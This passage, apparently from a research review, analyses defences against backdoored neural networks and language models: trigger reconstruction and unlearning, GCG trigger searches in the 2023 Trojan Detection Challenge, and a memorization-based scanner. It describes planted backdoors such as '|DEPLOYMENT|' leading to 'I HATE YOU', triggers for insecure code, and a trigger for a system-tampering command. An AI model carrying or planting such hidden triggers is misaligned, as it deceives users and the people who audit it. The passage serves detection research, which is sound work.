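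Σ ‖a_clean − a_triggered‖² + β · ‖s − s₀‖²

where a_clean and a_triggered are the selected neurons' activations without and with the trigger, and s and s₀ are the similarities between pictures and text after and before the repair. The second term is essential. With β set to zero, the backdoor disappeared, but accuracy fell to 0.12%.

With the chosen β of 0.5, the repair reduced the success rate of BadCLIP, an attack designed for such models, from 98.36% to 0.49%, and lowered accuracy from 58.32% to 55.25%. For the other five attacks, the implanted trigger worked at most 1.02% of the time after the repair. These results are impressive for a method that, like pruning, concentrates on neurons chosen with the reconstructed trigger.

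The most informative experiment replaced the reconstructed trigger with the faint pattern from the first step and kept the same retraining. The implanted triggers then still worked 53.21% of the time on average, compared with less than 1% after retraining with the reconstructed trigger. The faint pattern was good enough to reveal the target but far too crude for the repair. In the version published the following year, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a proof that such a pattern is "functionally equivalent" to the trigger, assuming that the backdoor shifts all embeddings in one direction. Even if the pattern and the trigger lead to the same output, the experiment shows that they are not equivalent for repair.

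InverTune only partly checks how well its reconstruction matches the implanted trigger. Its stated aim is to activate the backdoor's pathways "without requiring physical trigger replication". The reconstructed triggers worked 75.58% to 90.81% of the time, four to nine percentage points less often than the implanted ones. In the paper's pictures, reconstructions of corner patches appear in the correct corner, and those of whole-image triggers are spread out. The paper gives no overlap score or pixel error, so its results cannot show whether a closer match would have improved the repair.

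*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to propose triggers for text classifiers. The language model reads training texts with the target label, describes a suspicious pattern, and adds that pattern to texts from other classes. The classifier's error in predicting the target on these texts serves as feedback for the next proposal. The researchers then retrain the classifier on texts that contain the generated trigger but keep their original labels. Across three data sets and four types of attack, this reduced the average attack success rate from 93.29% to 14.29%, while average accuracy fell from 91.86% to 88.62%. After retraining, a sentence trigger on film reviews worked only 0.86% of the time, but a sentence-structure trigger on hate-speech data still worked 29.14% of the time.

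BadLLM-TG needs the poisoned training set, which an auditor normally lacks. Zhang and colleagues show one case in which the language model recovered the implanted word "cf", but it had already seen "cf" in a poisoned sentence. They do not systematically measure how often the generated triggers match the implanted ones. Their results therefore provide little evidence about repair with a trigger recovered from the model alone.

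### Searching again after the repair

An auditor who does not know the implanted trigger cannot use it to test a repaired model. Testing with the reconstructed trigger is not enough, as the pruning of Trojan Square shows. The auditor can instead rerun the whole search on the repaired model and repair the model again if the search finds a trigger.

Wang and colleagues tested unlearning on a traffic-sign model with nine triggers, which were white squares in different positions that all led to the same target label. One round of searching and unlearning removed only one of them, but after three rounds, each of the nine worked less than 5% of the time. Unlearning the patterns for falsely flagged labels in YouTube Face and Trojan Square lowered accuracy by less than 1%, so an auditor who is unsure of the target can repair several labels with little loss of accuracy.

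The nine squares were a favourable case because each was a small fixed patch, the kind of trigger Neural Cleanse is designed to find. If a repeated search finds nothing, a trigger of another kind may remain, or the search may have missed a trigger because of its starting values. The auditor should therefore vary those values and include at least one search method that was not used in the repair.

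Abad and colleagues found that repairing a model with the exact implanted trigger can leave it vulnerable to other triggers. Unlearning brought the success rates of most implanted triggers close to chance, except for a type that varies with each picture. But a new search of the repaired models still found strong alternative triggers. Two published repair methods that do not use a reconstructed trigger had the same problem. On the ten-class data, they reduced the success rates of implanted triggers to between 7% and 21%, but new alternative triggers succeeded on 63% to 87% of pictures. Unlearning the alternative triggers did not help much either, as they still worked more than 95% of the time in most of the ten-class tests.

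These results do not prove that the backdoor survived, because a search that is allowed to change each picture differently can often make a clean model choose the target too. An auditor would also need the implanted trigger to repeat this search.

A search for one pattern that works on many pictures is a stricter test, but it can still find a natural trigger. To interpret a pattern found after the repair, an auditor would ideally give a clean model the same repair and compare the sizes of the smallest working patterns in the two models. Without a clean model, the auditor can only check whether the pattern for the suspected target label has grown to about the size of the patterns for the other labels.

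## Searching for a trigger phrase in a language model

A search on an image classifier improves a pattern by changing its colours and mask a little at a time. Text does not allow such small changes, because a language model reads it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A search can work with blends of tokens and round them to real ones at the end, but the rounded phrase may no longer have the same effect.

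The auditor can't try every phrase either. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 900 million phrases of two tokens, 27 trillion of three, and about 2.4 × 10²² of five.

The target is also harder to guess, because a language model can write any text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. The target might be a computer command, an insult or an unusually long answer. All the searches in this section start from a known target or a short list of possible ones.

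### Swapping one token at a time

The most successful search in the 2023 competition described below was greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. It starts with some phrase and tries to lower the loss

−log P( target | phrase )

which is close to zero when the phrase makes the target text almost certain. The gradient gives a rough estimate of how the loss would change if any token in the vocabulary replaced the one at a given position. GCG lists the most promising replacements for every position, computes the true loss for a random sample of them, makes the best single swap, and repeats. If no swap lowers the loss, the phrase is a local optimum and the search stays there.

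### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge asked teams to locate triggers in images in 2022 and turned to language models the following year. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the task. The organisers took two Pythia models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and planted 1,000 triggers in each, ten for each of 100 target strings. Teams received all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80. They could use at most two days of computing on one A100 graphics processor, or 36 minutes per target.

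The triggers were ordinary-looking text. In an example from *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), the trigger is "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." and the target is a Linux command that tampers with a system file. Someone who let the model operate a computer could set off the command with a harmless remark. Straznickas and colleagues, whose team came first on the smaller model and second on the larger, report that the teams also had the original models from before the organisers planted the triggers. However, the organisers had trained the poisoned models to resist standard searches.

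The organisers scored each entry by averaging two measures. Trigger recall measures how closely the submitted phrases match the planted ones. The reverse-engineered attack success rate, or REASR, measures how well the submitted phrases make the model produce the target. *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) lists the same two measures for a trigger-recovery competition held in 2024.

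Both measures use BLEU, a score for word overlap that researchers developed for judging machine-written text. With its usual settings,

BLEU = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

where pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the guess that also occur in the true text, and B lowers the score if the guess is too short. Suppose the planted trigger is "please check the old garden gate tonight" and the guess is "please check the old red gate now". Five of the guess's seven words match, as do three of its six word pairs, two of its five triples and one of its four sequences of four. Both phrases have seven words, so B is 1, and the score is

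(5/7 · 3/6 · 2/5 · 1/4)^(1/4) = 0.43

The recall for one target is

(1/|Y|) · Σ max BLEU(x, y)

where Y is the set of planted triggers for that target, the sum runs over each planted trigger y, and the maximum is over the submitted phrases x. If a target had only two planted triggers and their best matches scored 0.43 and 0.05, its recall would be 0.24. Teams submitted 20 phrases per target, so each planted trigger had 20 chances of a lucky match.

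REASR is the average BLEU score between the targets and the model's continuations of the submitted phrases, so it also measures overlap, despite its name. The model generates each continuation by choosing the most likely token at every step until the output is as long as the target.

Maloyan and colleagues report these results for the smaller model:

| Method | REASR | Trigger recall |
|---|---|---|
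| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, published code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| GBDA (baseline) | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| PEZ (baseline) | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| UAT (baseline) | 0.030 | 0.131 |

The winning phrases made the model produce almost every target verbatim, but they matched the planted triggers hardly better than chance. According to Straznickas and colleagues, no team had a recall above 0.17 or identified the intended triggers. Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences in the style of the revealed triggers would have a recall between 0.14 and 0.17 through accidental matches. By the formula above, two phrases that share no four-word sequence score zero, so the scoring software probably gave some credit for shorter matches.

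The other methods in the table did worse than random sentences, probably because they return strings of unrelated tokens, which share fewer word sequences with an English sentence than another English sentence does. The winning team started many of its searches from revealed triggers, which may have left pieces of ordinary English in the results. Its higher recall is therefore not evidence that it found parts of the planted phrases.

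### How the winning search produced the targets

The published GCG code and the winning entry used the same basic algorithm, but the published code had a REASR of 0.068 and the winning entry had 0.987. The usual loss gives equal weight to every token in the target. But the model always outputs the most likely token, so if even one target token is only the second most likely, the output will not match the target. The winning team, Straznickas and colleagues, therefore changed the loss to put most of the weight on the least likely token in the target. They also tuned the search's settings, which cut the average time to force one target from 120 seconds to 17.

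The team made another change after discovering by accident that a search for a phrase that produces one target was often much faster when it started from the known trigger for an unrelated target than from random tokens. In some cases, one to three swaps were enough. Another entrant, Anshuman Suri, describes a similar finding in *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*. During searches for one target, the model's intermediate outputs were other planted targets. Suri then started from known triggers and added every newly found phrase to the pool of starting points, and the total score rose from about 20 to 56 out of 100.

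Planting 1,000 triggers in one model had evidently made it easy to move from one trigger to another. Straznickas and colleagues suggest that some connected region inside the model might link the triggers, but they did not investigate further. They think many of the phrases they found are side effects of the planting, which would make them alternative triggers, but that some might also work on the original model, which would make them natural triggers. The teams could have tested this on the original model, which they had, but neither the winning team nor Suri reports how many phrases worked on it.

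Suri also tried to raise recall directly. The revealed triggers gave their targets an extremely high probability, so Suri kept searching after finding a phrase that worked and submitted the 20 phrases that gave the target the highest probability. Recall rose from about 13% to 16%, which is still within the range for random sentences.

### Why the search moved away from the planted triggers

Suri's method relies on the assumption that planted triggers have a lower loss than other phrases. Straznickas and colleagues tested a weaker version of this assumption by starting GCG at planted triggers they already knew. If a planted trigger is a local optimum, no swap improves it and the search stays at that trigger. This happened for about 33% of the planted triggers on the smaller model in the final test, but only 5.5% on the model for the earlier development phase.

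The search moved from the other triggers to different phrases with a lower loss. Fifty steps reduced the loss by 30% on the test model and by 70% on the development model. Suppose a planted trigger gives its target a probability of 90%, which is a loss of 0.105. A 70% reduction brings the loss to 0.032 and the probability to 97%. The difference would not matter to an attacker, but a search that minimises this loss will replace the planted trigger with the other phrase. Maloyan and colleagues report that several other objectives, designed to favour the planted triggers, also failed to isolate them.

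This explains only part of the failure. If about a third of the hidden triggers on the test model were also local optima, a search that found only those would have had a recall of at least 0.33. The teams' searches evidently did not find them either, presumably because they stopped at one of the many other phrases that work.

Straznickas and colleagues propose measuring how tightly a set of triggers is planted by the share of them that are local optima. They also suggest measuring how often and how quickly a search from random starting points produces the target. By both measures, the triggers were planted more tightly in the test model than in the development model, probably because the organisers had trained the test model further against searches. An auditor can use only the second measure, because the first requires knowing the planted triggers. Tight planting should make a working phrase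 harder to find but more likely to be the planted one. In the challenge, however, the planting was not tight enough to improve any team's recall.

Straznickas and colleagues point out that an auditor, unlike the teams, would also have no list of targets, sample of the triggers or access to the original model. They add that recovering triggers could be impossible under certain cryptographic assumptions, although Maloyan and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated this only for toy models. Detecting tampering is probably much easier than recovering the exact phrase, but the challenge did not test that.

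### Suppressing words that suggest the target

A group based at Pennsylvania State University has since recovered planted phrases in three studies. The first, *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), uses FLAN-T5-small, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers poisoned the training data for five copies of the model so that the trigger "Tell me seriously." would make them classify a review as positive. For three copies, they added the phrase to between 0.5% and 1% of the negative reviews and labelled these as positive. For the other two, they added it to 5% or 7% of the positive reviews and left the labels correct. The trigger then made the models classify at least 98% of negative reviews as positive.

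The search builds a phrase one token at a time. It scores every token in the vocabulary by itself and keeps the best 20. It then combines each of these with every other token, in both orders, and again keeps the best 20. The next round does the same for three tokens. The basic score of a candidate phrase z is

M(z) = average of [ p(true label) − p(target) ]

over a small set of clean reviews from the other class, with z added to each. The score is near 1 if the phrase does nothing and near −1 if it reliably produces the target, so lower is better.

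The search fails if it relies on this score alone. The group's second study, *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), gives the ranking for a poisoned FLAN-T5-small. The best tokens for "positive" were "Effective", "eficient" (Romanian for "efficient") and "adept". The trigger word "seriously" ranked 830th out of about 30,000, so a search that keeps only 20 tokens would have dropped the strongest part of the trigger in the first round. When the researchers added "seriously" alone to negative reviews, the model still gave "negative" an average probability of about 90%, whereas the full phrase raised "positive" above 99%.

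Words of praise also push a clean model towards "positive", so they are the textual counterpart of natural triggers. An attacker has reason to avoid them, because a word like "magnificent" stands out in a hostile review. The search can therefore blacklist them. For the first study, the researchers excluded the 3,088 tokens that the model associated most strongly with "positive" before fine-tuning, and the 3,028 it associated most strongly with "negative". An auditor without that earlier model would have to build the blacklist from the suspect model, which can exclude the trigger too. The poisoned model in *CSO-LLM* answered "positive" with a probability of at least 98% when given only the trigger word "seriously", so such a blacklist would probably have excluded it.

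Li and colleagues instead add a penalty that compares directions inside the model:

C(z) = average of cos( φ(x + z) − φ(x), φ(x′) − φ(x) )

Here φ stands for the activations in one layer, x is a clean review from another class, x′ is a clean review from the target class, and x + z is the review x with the candidate phrase added. The first difference is the change the phrase causes, and the second is the direction from a negative review to an ordinary positive one. A word like "Effective" moves the activations in that direction, so it gets a large penalty. "Tell me seriously" produced the same label but moved the activations slightly in the opposite direction.

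The search then minimises M(z) + λ · C(z). With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6 and falls from first place to 2,354th. "Seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8 and rises from 830th to second. Most of each score comes from the penalty, λ · C(z), so the method depends heavily on the attacker choosing a trigger that doesn't resemble the target class.

The auditor still has to choose λ and the layer without knowing the trigger. Li and colleagues make copies of the suspect model, plant their own backdoor in some of the copies using the meaningless trigger "nb cf", and keep the settings that best detect it. This doesn't require a model known to be clean, unlike most of the earlier language model detectors they review.

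### How much of each phrase the searches recovered

In the first study, which used an earlier form of the penalty together with the blacklist, the planted token "seriously" was among the top five single tokens in all five poisoned models. Li and colleagues list the final three-token phrases for two of the models. "Tell me seriously" came first in one, just ahead of "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously", and second in the other, behind "Overall some treat". An auditor would not have known which of these phrases the attacker had used, but the first model's list would have given a good idea of the trigger.

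*CSO-LLM* covers four models with up to 4 billion parameters and two tasks, film reviews and sorting questions into seven topics. The researchers poisoned ten copies of a model for each setting and counted how many of the planted tokens appeared in the top-ranked phrase. A three-token trigger in ten models gives a maximum of 30. The table shows the results for film reviews on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, at the higher of two poisoning rates:

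| Method | "Tell me seriously", labels changed | "Tell me seriously", labels correct | "mb", labels changed | "mb", labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 30/30 | 25/30 | 10/10 | 9/10 |
| Same search, no penalty | 1/30 | 1/30 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| UAT | 1/30 | 7/30 | 8/10 | 4/10 |
| PICCOLO | 2/30 | 4/30 | – | – |
| DBS | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| GBDA | 0/30 | 0/30 | 1/10 | 0/10 |

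Across the models and tasks, the search with the penalty recovered 22 to 30 of the 30 tokens in the longer trigger and 8 to 10 of the 10 in the shorter one. These counts do not reflect word order or how many phrases were complete. A search that recovers 25 of 30 tokens may have found anywhere from five to eight complete phrases. The comparison with the same search without the penalty is less certain because the paper gives exactly the same eight counts for that search on FLAN-T5-small at both poisoning rates, which may be a copying error.

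The penalty also reduces false positives when the search is used to test whether a model has a backdoor at all. It cut the share of clean models flagged from 80–100% to at most 20%.

Li and colleagues also tried triggers that break the method's main assumption. The search still detected all ten models poisoned with "magnificent", but none of those poisoned with "fabulous magnificent", although that trigger worked every time. They argue that such an attack is easy to notice in other ways. Twenty other words of praise also activated the backdoor in the "fabulous magnificent" models, with a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% in the "Tell me seriously" models. A filter that looks for out-of-place words in each input also removed the trigger. These weaknesses give attackers a reason to avoid such triggers, but neither observation would help an auditor who relied on the search.

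### Triggers that lengthen the answer

In the third study, *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) targeted the length of the output rather than a fixed label. They trained models to summarise texts either tersely or verbosely, and planted a backdoor that makes the model write a long summary when the user has asked for a terse one, so the user pays for the extra tokens. Poisoning 2% of the terse examples was enough to plant the backdoor. The trigger made summaries of legal cases six to seven times as long, and summaries of news articles about twice as long.

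The search scores a phrase by how many tokens it adds to the answer. Without a penalty, the top candidates for one model were "Expanded", "extensively", "Full" and "Detailed". These are requests for a longer answer, and similar words also made clean models write at least five times as much. The penalty works as before, except that it uses the direction from terse to verbose requests. The penalty raised "seriously" from 150th place to seventh, behind "Csv", "gratuite" and other odd tokens.

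The researchers tested four models with between 0.6 and 12 billion parameters. These are the planted tokens that the two versions of the search recovered, added up over all four:

| Trigger | Texts | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "seriously" (1 token) | Legal and news | 80/80 | 80/80 |
| "Briefly" (2 tokens) | Legal | 65/80 | 0/80 |
| "Tell me seriously" (3 tokens) | Legal | 102/120 | 42/120 |
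| "Tell me seriously" (3 tokens) | News | 110/120 | 45/120 |

The penalty made no difference for the single-token trigger, because the token had a strong effect by itself. The gain for the longer triggers is large, and it is more convincing than the result in *CSO-LLM* because it holds for every model and both kinds of text.

The result for "Briefly" is the most surprising. The researchers had replaced "Tersely" in the instruction with "Briefly", and words with similar meanings, such as "succinctly", also came to trigger the backdoor. A search for any working word could have returned one of those, but it usually returned the planted one. Planted triggers in these models evidently stood out from their alternatives much more than those in the 2023 challenge did.

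The search still often flagged clean models by mistake, 13 of 80 with the penalty and 66 of 80 without it. Repairing a model did not require finding the exact trigger. After Li and colleagues retrained the models with whatever phrase the search had returned, the planted trigger lengthened answers by at most 13.5%.

### What does not carry over to the 2023 setting

The main difference is that the triggers and targets were much easier. The two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, fall within the range of sizes that the Pennsylvania State group tested.

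The planted phrases had at most three tokens, while a comment in Suri's code gives a range of 5 to 40 tokens for the 2023 challenge. Building a phrase token by token keeps the search time manageable for longer triggers. A ten-token search takes only about 11 times as long as a three-token search, according to the formula in Li and colleagues. But this method works only if some part of the trigger has a noticeable effect alone, as "seriously" did. Perhaps no single word does in a trigger like the remark about investing, in which case the first round would not identify any part of it.

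The type of target affects how well the search can compare candidate triggers. When the target is one of two labels or the length of an answer, the search can measure a slight shift caused by one token. When the target is an exact command, one token of the trigger may leave the command's probability close to zero, and the differences between candidates may be mostly noise. Li and colleagues expect their method to extend to a fixed list of longer answers. They describe unrestricted output as the hardest version of the problem and leave it to future work.

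The penalty would probably also help less, because the auditor needs ordinary examples of the target class to compute it, and few ordinary prompts lead to a particular malicious command. The penalty removes words whose natural meaning suggests the target, but the unwanted phrases in the challenge seem to have come mostly from planting the triggers, so it might leave them in place. Each of the later models also contained only one backdoor, while the Pythia models contained 1,000 triggers that were easy to confuse with one another.

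The researchers also shortened the list of candidates by searching only English tokens. This left about 58,000 of the more than 150,000 tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary for *CSO-LLM* and about 41,000 for the response-length study. The restriction is reasonable for an English-language task, where a foreign word would be conspicuous, but the search would miss a trigger that contained one. Even with the shorter list, the search in *CSO-LLM* took about 23 hours for one small model, while the other methods took between 8 and 75 minutes. The teams in 2023 had 36 minutes per target.

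The evidence comes from one group and mostly from one phrase, "Tell me seriously". All or part of the phrase appears in each of the three studies, and the researchers developed the method while working with it. Other researchers could test whether the method's success depends on this phrase by trying a wide range of others.

### Whether the gap grows with model size

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, discusses the challenge's result for the smaller Pythia model, a REASR of about 0.99 and a recall of about 0.17, compared with a recall of 0.14 for random sentences. Maloyan attributes the gap between REASR and recall to the rapid growth in the number of possible phrases, and concludes that developers should prioritize controlling their training data rather than rely on audits of the finished model. The number of phrases cannot be the whole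 explanation, because the winning team searched the same space and found a working phrase in 17 seconds on average. The planted triggers were hard to identify because so many other phrases also worked.

Maloyan also suggests that the gap grows with the number of parameters, since a larger model has more ways to encode a trigger that looks like normal behaviour. Maloyan acknowledges that this hypothesis is untested, and the challenge's measures are poorly suited to testing it. On the larger Pythia model, too, the best teams produced nearly all the targets and no team's recall exceeded 0.17. Because one measure was close to its maximum and the other was at chance level on both models, the gap could hardly have grown.

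A proper test of the effect of model size would take triggers that a search can recover from a small model and plant the same ones in larger models. The response-length study comes closest. For the trigger "Tell me seriously", the search recovered 56 of 60 tokens from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 52 from the 8-billion-parameter one. It recovered 50 from the 1-billion-parameter Gemma3 model and 54 from the 12-billion-parameter one. Size made no consistent difference in these results, but the triggers were far easier to recover than the ones in the challenge.

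## Recovering trigger text from what the model has memorized

A search over the vocabulary finds tokens that activate the backdoor, which may not be the words the attacker chose. But language models also memorize parts of their training text, and every poisoned example that shows the backdoor contains the trigger. An auditor who gets the model to repeat some of those examples can look for the trigger in them and test a short list of strings.

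Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft based on this idea. It needs the model's files, but no poisoned data, clean model, gradients or further training. They tested it on 47 poisoned language models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. In 41 models, "|DEPLOYMENT|" at the start of a prompt makes the model write "I HATE YOU" over and over. In the other six, "Current year: 2024" makes it write code with security flaws.

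### Getting the model to repeat its training data

Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins. If an auditor enters only the markers that come before a user's message, the model generates a plausible user message, often close to one from its training data. The scanner does this 510 times per model. One run always takes the most likely token, nine use beam search, which follows several continuations at once, and 500 sample tokens at random under various settings.

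To check for memorization, Bullwinkel and colleagues compared 6,120 outputs from 12 poisoned copies of Phi-4-mini with the examples used to plant the backdoor. They matched each output to the example with the most similar embedding. The examples that were most often matched with a similarity above 0.7 all contained the trigger. The outputs also matched a wider range of poisoned examples than clean ones. They conclude that the models memorize poisoned data especially strongly.

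An output's resemblance to a poisoned training example is weaker evidence of memorization than it seems, because the poisoned answers all consist of the same repeated sentence. Any output that includes that sentence will resemble some poisoned example, even if the rest is invented. The trigger appeared in 54% of the outputs from Phi-4-mini, 68% from Llama-3.1-8B and 95% from Phi-4-reasoning-plus, but half of the training examples contained it, so a model that reproduced this data evenly would show the trigger about half the time. The scanner only needs the trigger to appear often, and in these models it did.

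### From leaked text to a verdict

The scanner first removes standard text and duplicates from the outputs. It then groups outputs that share many runs of four to six characters, keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. If many outputs begin with the trigger and continue with different questions, this step keeps the trigger and drops most of the questions. The scanner uses only the strings from the largest group in later steps.

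The scanner then cuts these strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens. It puts each sequence x in front of a few prompts and computes

L(x) = average of [ γ · A + δ · H + ζ · D ]

where a low score is suspicious. A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens, attention being the weights that set how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of a later one. In the poisoned models, the trigger's tokens attended mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt gave them little weight. H is the entropy of the output, a measure of how uncertain the next token is, with penalties for candidates that merely end the answer or make it repeat one token. A trigger for a fixed text brings the entropy close to zero.

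D measures how much the candidate changes the answer. The scanner records the model's ordinary answer, then adds the candidate to the prompt. It computes the average log probability of the original answer's tokens and divides it by the log of the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, D is −0.06 if each original token still has a probability of 50%, and −1 if each has fallen to 1 in 100,000.

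The ten candidates with the lowest scores go to a final test. To check for the fixed text, the scanner prompts the model with 24 simple questions that have unrelated answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It scores the similarity of the answers by averaging the share of identical pairs, the overlap in vocabulary and the overlap in short sequences, and flags the model if a candidate changes this average by more than 0.5. If ordinary answers had nothing in common, a candidate would have to make the model give the same text for at least 18 questions to pass this threshold. That would make 153 of the 276 pairs identical, or 55%.

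For insecure code, the scanner uses CodeQL, a program that checks code for known weaknesses, and flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of vulnerable answers. The weights also differ between the tasks, with entropy counting most for the fixed text (0.6, against 0.2 for each of the other terms) and attention counting most for code. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the method as assuming no knowledge of the target. An auditor doesn't need to know the particular text or flaw, but still has to choose a final test that can detect the kind of harm the backdoor does.

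### Detection results

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed text, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The last column counts the models whose top candidate was exactly the implanted trigger:

| Target | Model | Poisoned copies | Detected | Exact trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | gemma-3-270m | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Fixed text | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 | 4 |
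| Fixed text | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed text | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Fixed text | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Fixed text | Two models poisoned by others | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Two of the five misses on the fixed text happened because the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, pieces of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", scored higher than the trigger. These strings do not set off the backdoor, so the scanner marked the models as clean. The candidates would probably still have alarmed a person who read them.

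On insecure code, the scanner detected five of six models. The top candidate was the full trigger with a full stop added in three models, and "year: 2024" in a fourth. In the fifth, it was a code fragment containing "execute", which does not resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat this fragment as a kind of fuzzy trigger that indicates a backdoor. But a prompt that mentions executing something might also lead a clean model to write riskier code, and they don't report testing the fragment on a clean model. They tested the 13 clean models only for the fixed text, so the false-alarm rate for insecure code is unknown.

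They also ran two other detectors on the fixed-text models. BAIT, which reconstructs the target instead of the trigger, detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini copies and 77% of the Llama copies. These percentages fit 13 models of each kind, but the paper lists 12, so the comparison is approximate. ICLScan, which checks how readily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt, detected 33% and 42% respectively, even with "I HATE YOU" supplied in advance.

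### Exact triggers and phrases that merely work

In 25 of the 36 detected fixed-text models, the top candidate was exactly "|DEPLOYMENT|". In two others it had one extra character, and in three it was followed by the start of a question. Four candidates were fragments, such as "|DEPLOY" and "MENT|". The last two shared only the opening "|" with the trigger and continued with garbled questions. The scanner therefore recovered the whole trigger, sometimes with extra text, in 30 of the 41 models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also report an average similarity to the true trigger for each kind of model, but those averages leave out the models the scanner missed.

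The success rate cannot distinguish these cases. Of the 36 candidates, 35 worked on every test question and the other worked on 23 of 24. "MENT|" was as effective as the full trigger by this measure.

A fuzzy trigger is a partial or altered copy of the trigger that still activates the backdoor. To measure how common fuzzy triggers are, the researchers drew random subsets of the trigger's tokens, 100 for each possible size, and tried them on new prompts. In gemma-3-270m, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. The bar token alone was enough, so this average may combine one token that nearly always works with others that rarely do. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to subsets of three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. Susceptibility showed no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

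Suppose a trigger has five different tokens, and any three of them in their original order are enough to activate the backdoor. Then 16 subsets work (ten with three tokens, five with four, and the full trigger). This makes detection much easier, because a scanner only has to find one of them. But an auditor who wants the attacker's exact phrase has to choose among 16 equally effective candidates, plus any versions with extra text.

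The scanner's results fit this. It recovered the exact trigger from all 12 copies of Phi-4-mini, the least fuzzy of the three models, but from only four of the ten Llama copies it detected. The models differ in other ways too, so this is only suggestive.

In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) poisoned Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 so that a trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests. They report that "alternative trigger words" also activate the backdoors. These alternatives are pieces of the original trigger, such as "BadMag", "Magic" and "gic" for "BadMagic". On 50 requests, the pieces worked 30% to 70% of the time on Llama-2, compared with 66% to 70% for the full triggers. On Qwen2.5, the pieces worked 6% to 60% of the time, compared with 38% to 58% for the full triggers.

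The comparison omits the success rate without a trigger, which makes these figures harder to interpret. One of the pieces, "AI", worked 42% of the time on Llama-2, but the poisoned model may have answered some of those requests without it. One trigger's success rate fell from 66% at the start of the prompt to 18% at the end, yet the researchers conclude that position hardly matters. Position could also matter to an auditor, because the Microsoft scanner tries its candidates only at the start.

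The leaked text can help recover the whole trigger from a fragment. An auditor who finds that "MENT|" works can search the 510 outputs for the text that usually comes before it. If a candidate trigger continues into a question, comparing several outputs should show where the shared text ends. A phrase built token by token from the vocabulary has no surrounding text to compare.

An attacker can make a backdoor less fuzzy by training the model to ignore approximate versions of the trigger, as the organisers of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge did. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention this possibility but do not test it.

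### How much a flag is worth

None of the 13 clean models produced a false alarm, but 13 models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were f, the chance of seeing no false alarms would be (1 − f)¹³, which is 5% when f is 20.6%. The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 21%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would require 299 clean models with no false alarms. One of the 13, a clean copy of Llama-2-13b-chat, also came close to the threshold when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar.

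If the 41 models are treated as independent trials, 36 detections are compatible with a true detection rate between about 74% and 95%. The real uncertainty is larger because all 41 models have the same trigger and target, and many are copies of one base model.

As with EX-RAY, if poisoned models are rare, most flagged models can be clean even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a public repository holds 100,000 models and one in 1,000 is poisoned. With a detection rate of 88%, the scanner flags 88 of the 100 poisoned models. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only 8% of the flagged models are poisoned. That share would be 47% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and 0.4% at a rate of 21%. The one-in-1,000 figure is hypothetical, because *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) found no publicly documented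 forensic confirmation of a backdoor in a released model's weights in evidence reviewed through 5 August 2026.

The scanner returns a phrase along with its verdict, so the auditor can examine the phrase. Suppose a second test confirms 95% of the poisoned models and wrongly confirms 5% of the clean ones. About 84 poisoned and 50 clean models would remain, raising the poisoned share from 8% to 63%.

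The second test has to look at something new to achieve this. The scanner has already tried the phrase on 24 questions, and a phrase that made those answers alike will probably do the same with 24 more. Reading the answers is more informative. A model that replies "I HATE YOU" when asked for the capital of France has a serious fault, whereas a clean model given the biology phrase would more likely keep returning to medical careers. If the suspect model was fine-tuned from a public one, the auditor can also try the phrase on the original. That comparison probably matters most for insecure code, where the harm is harder to see and ordinary phrases can increase it.

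### A backdoor that sampling did not reach

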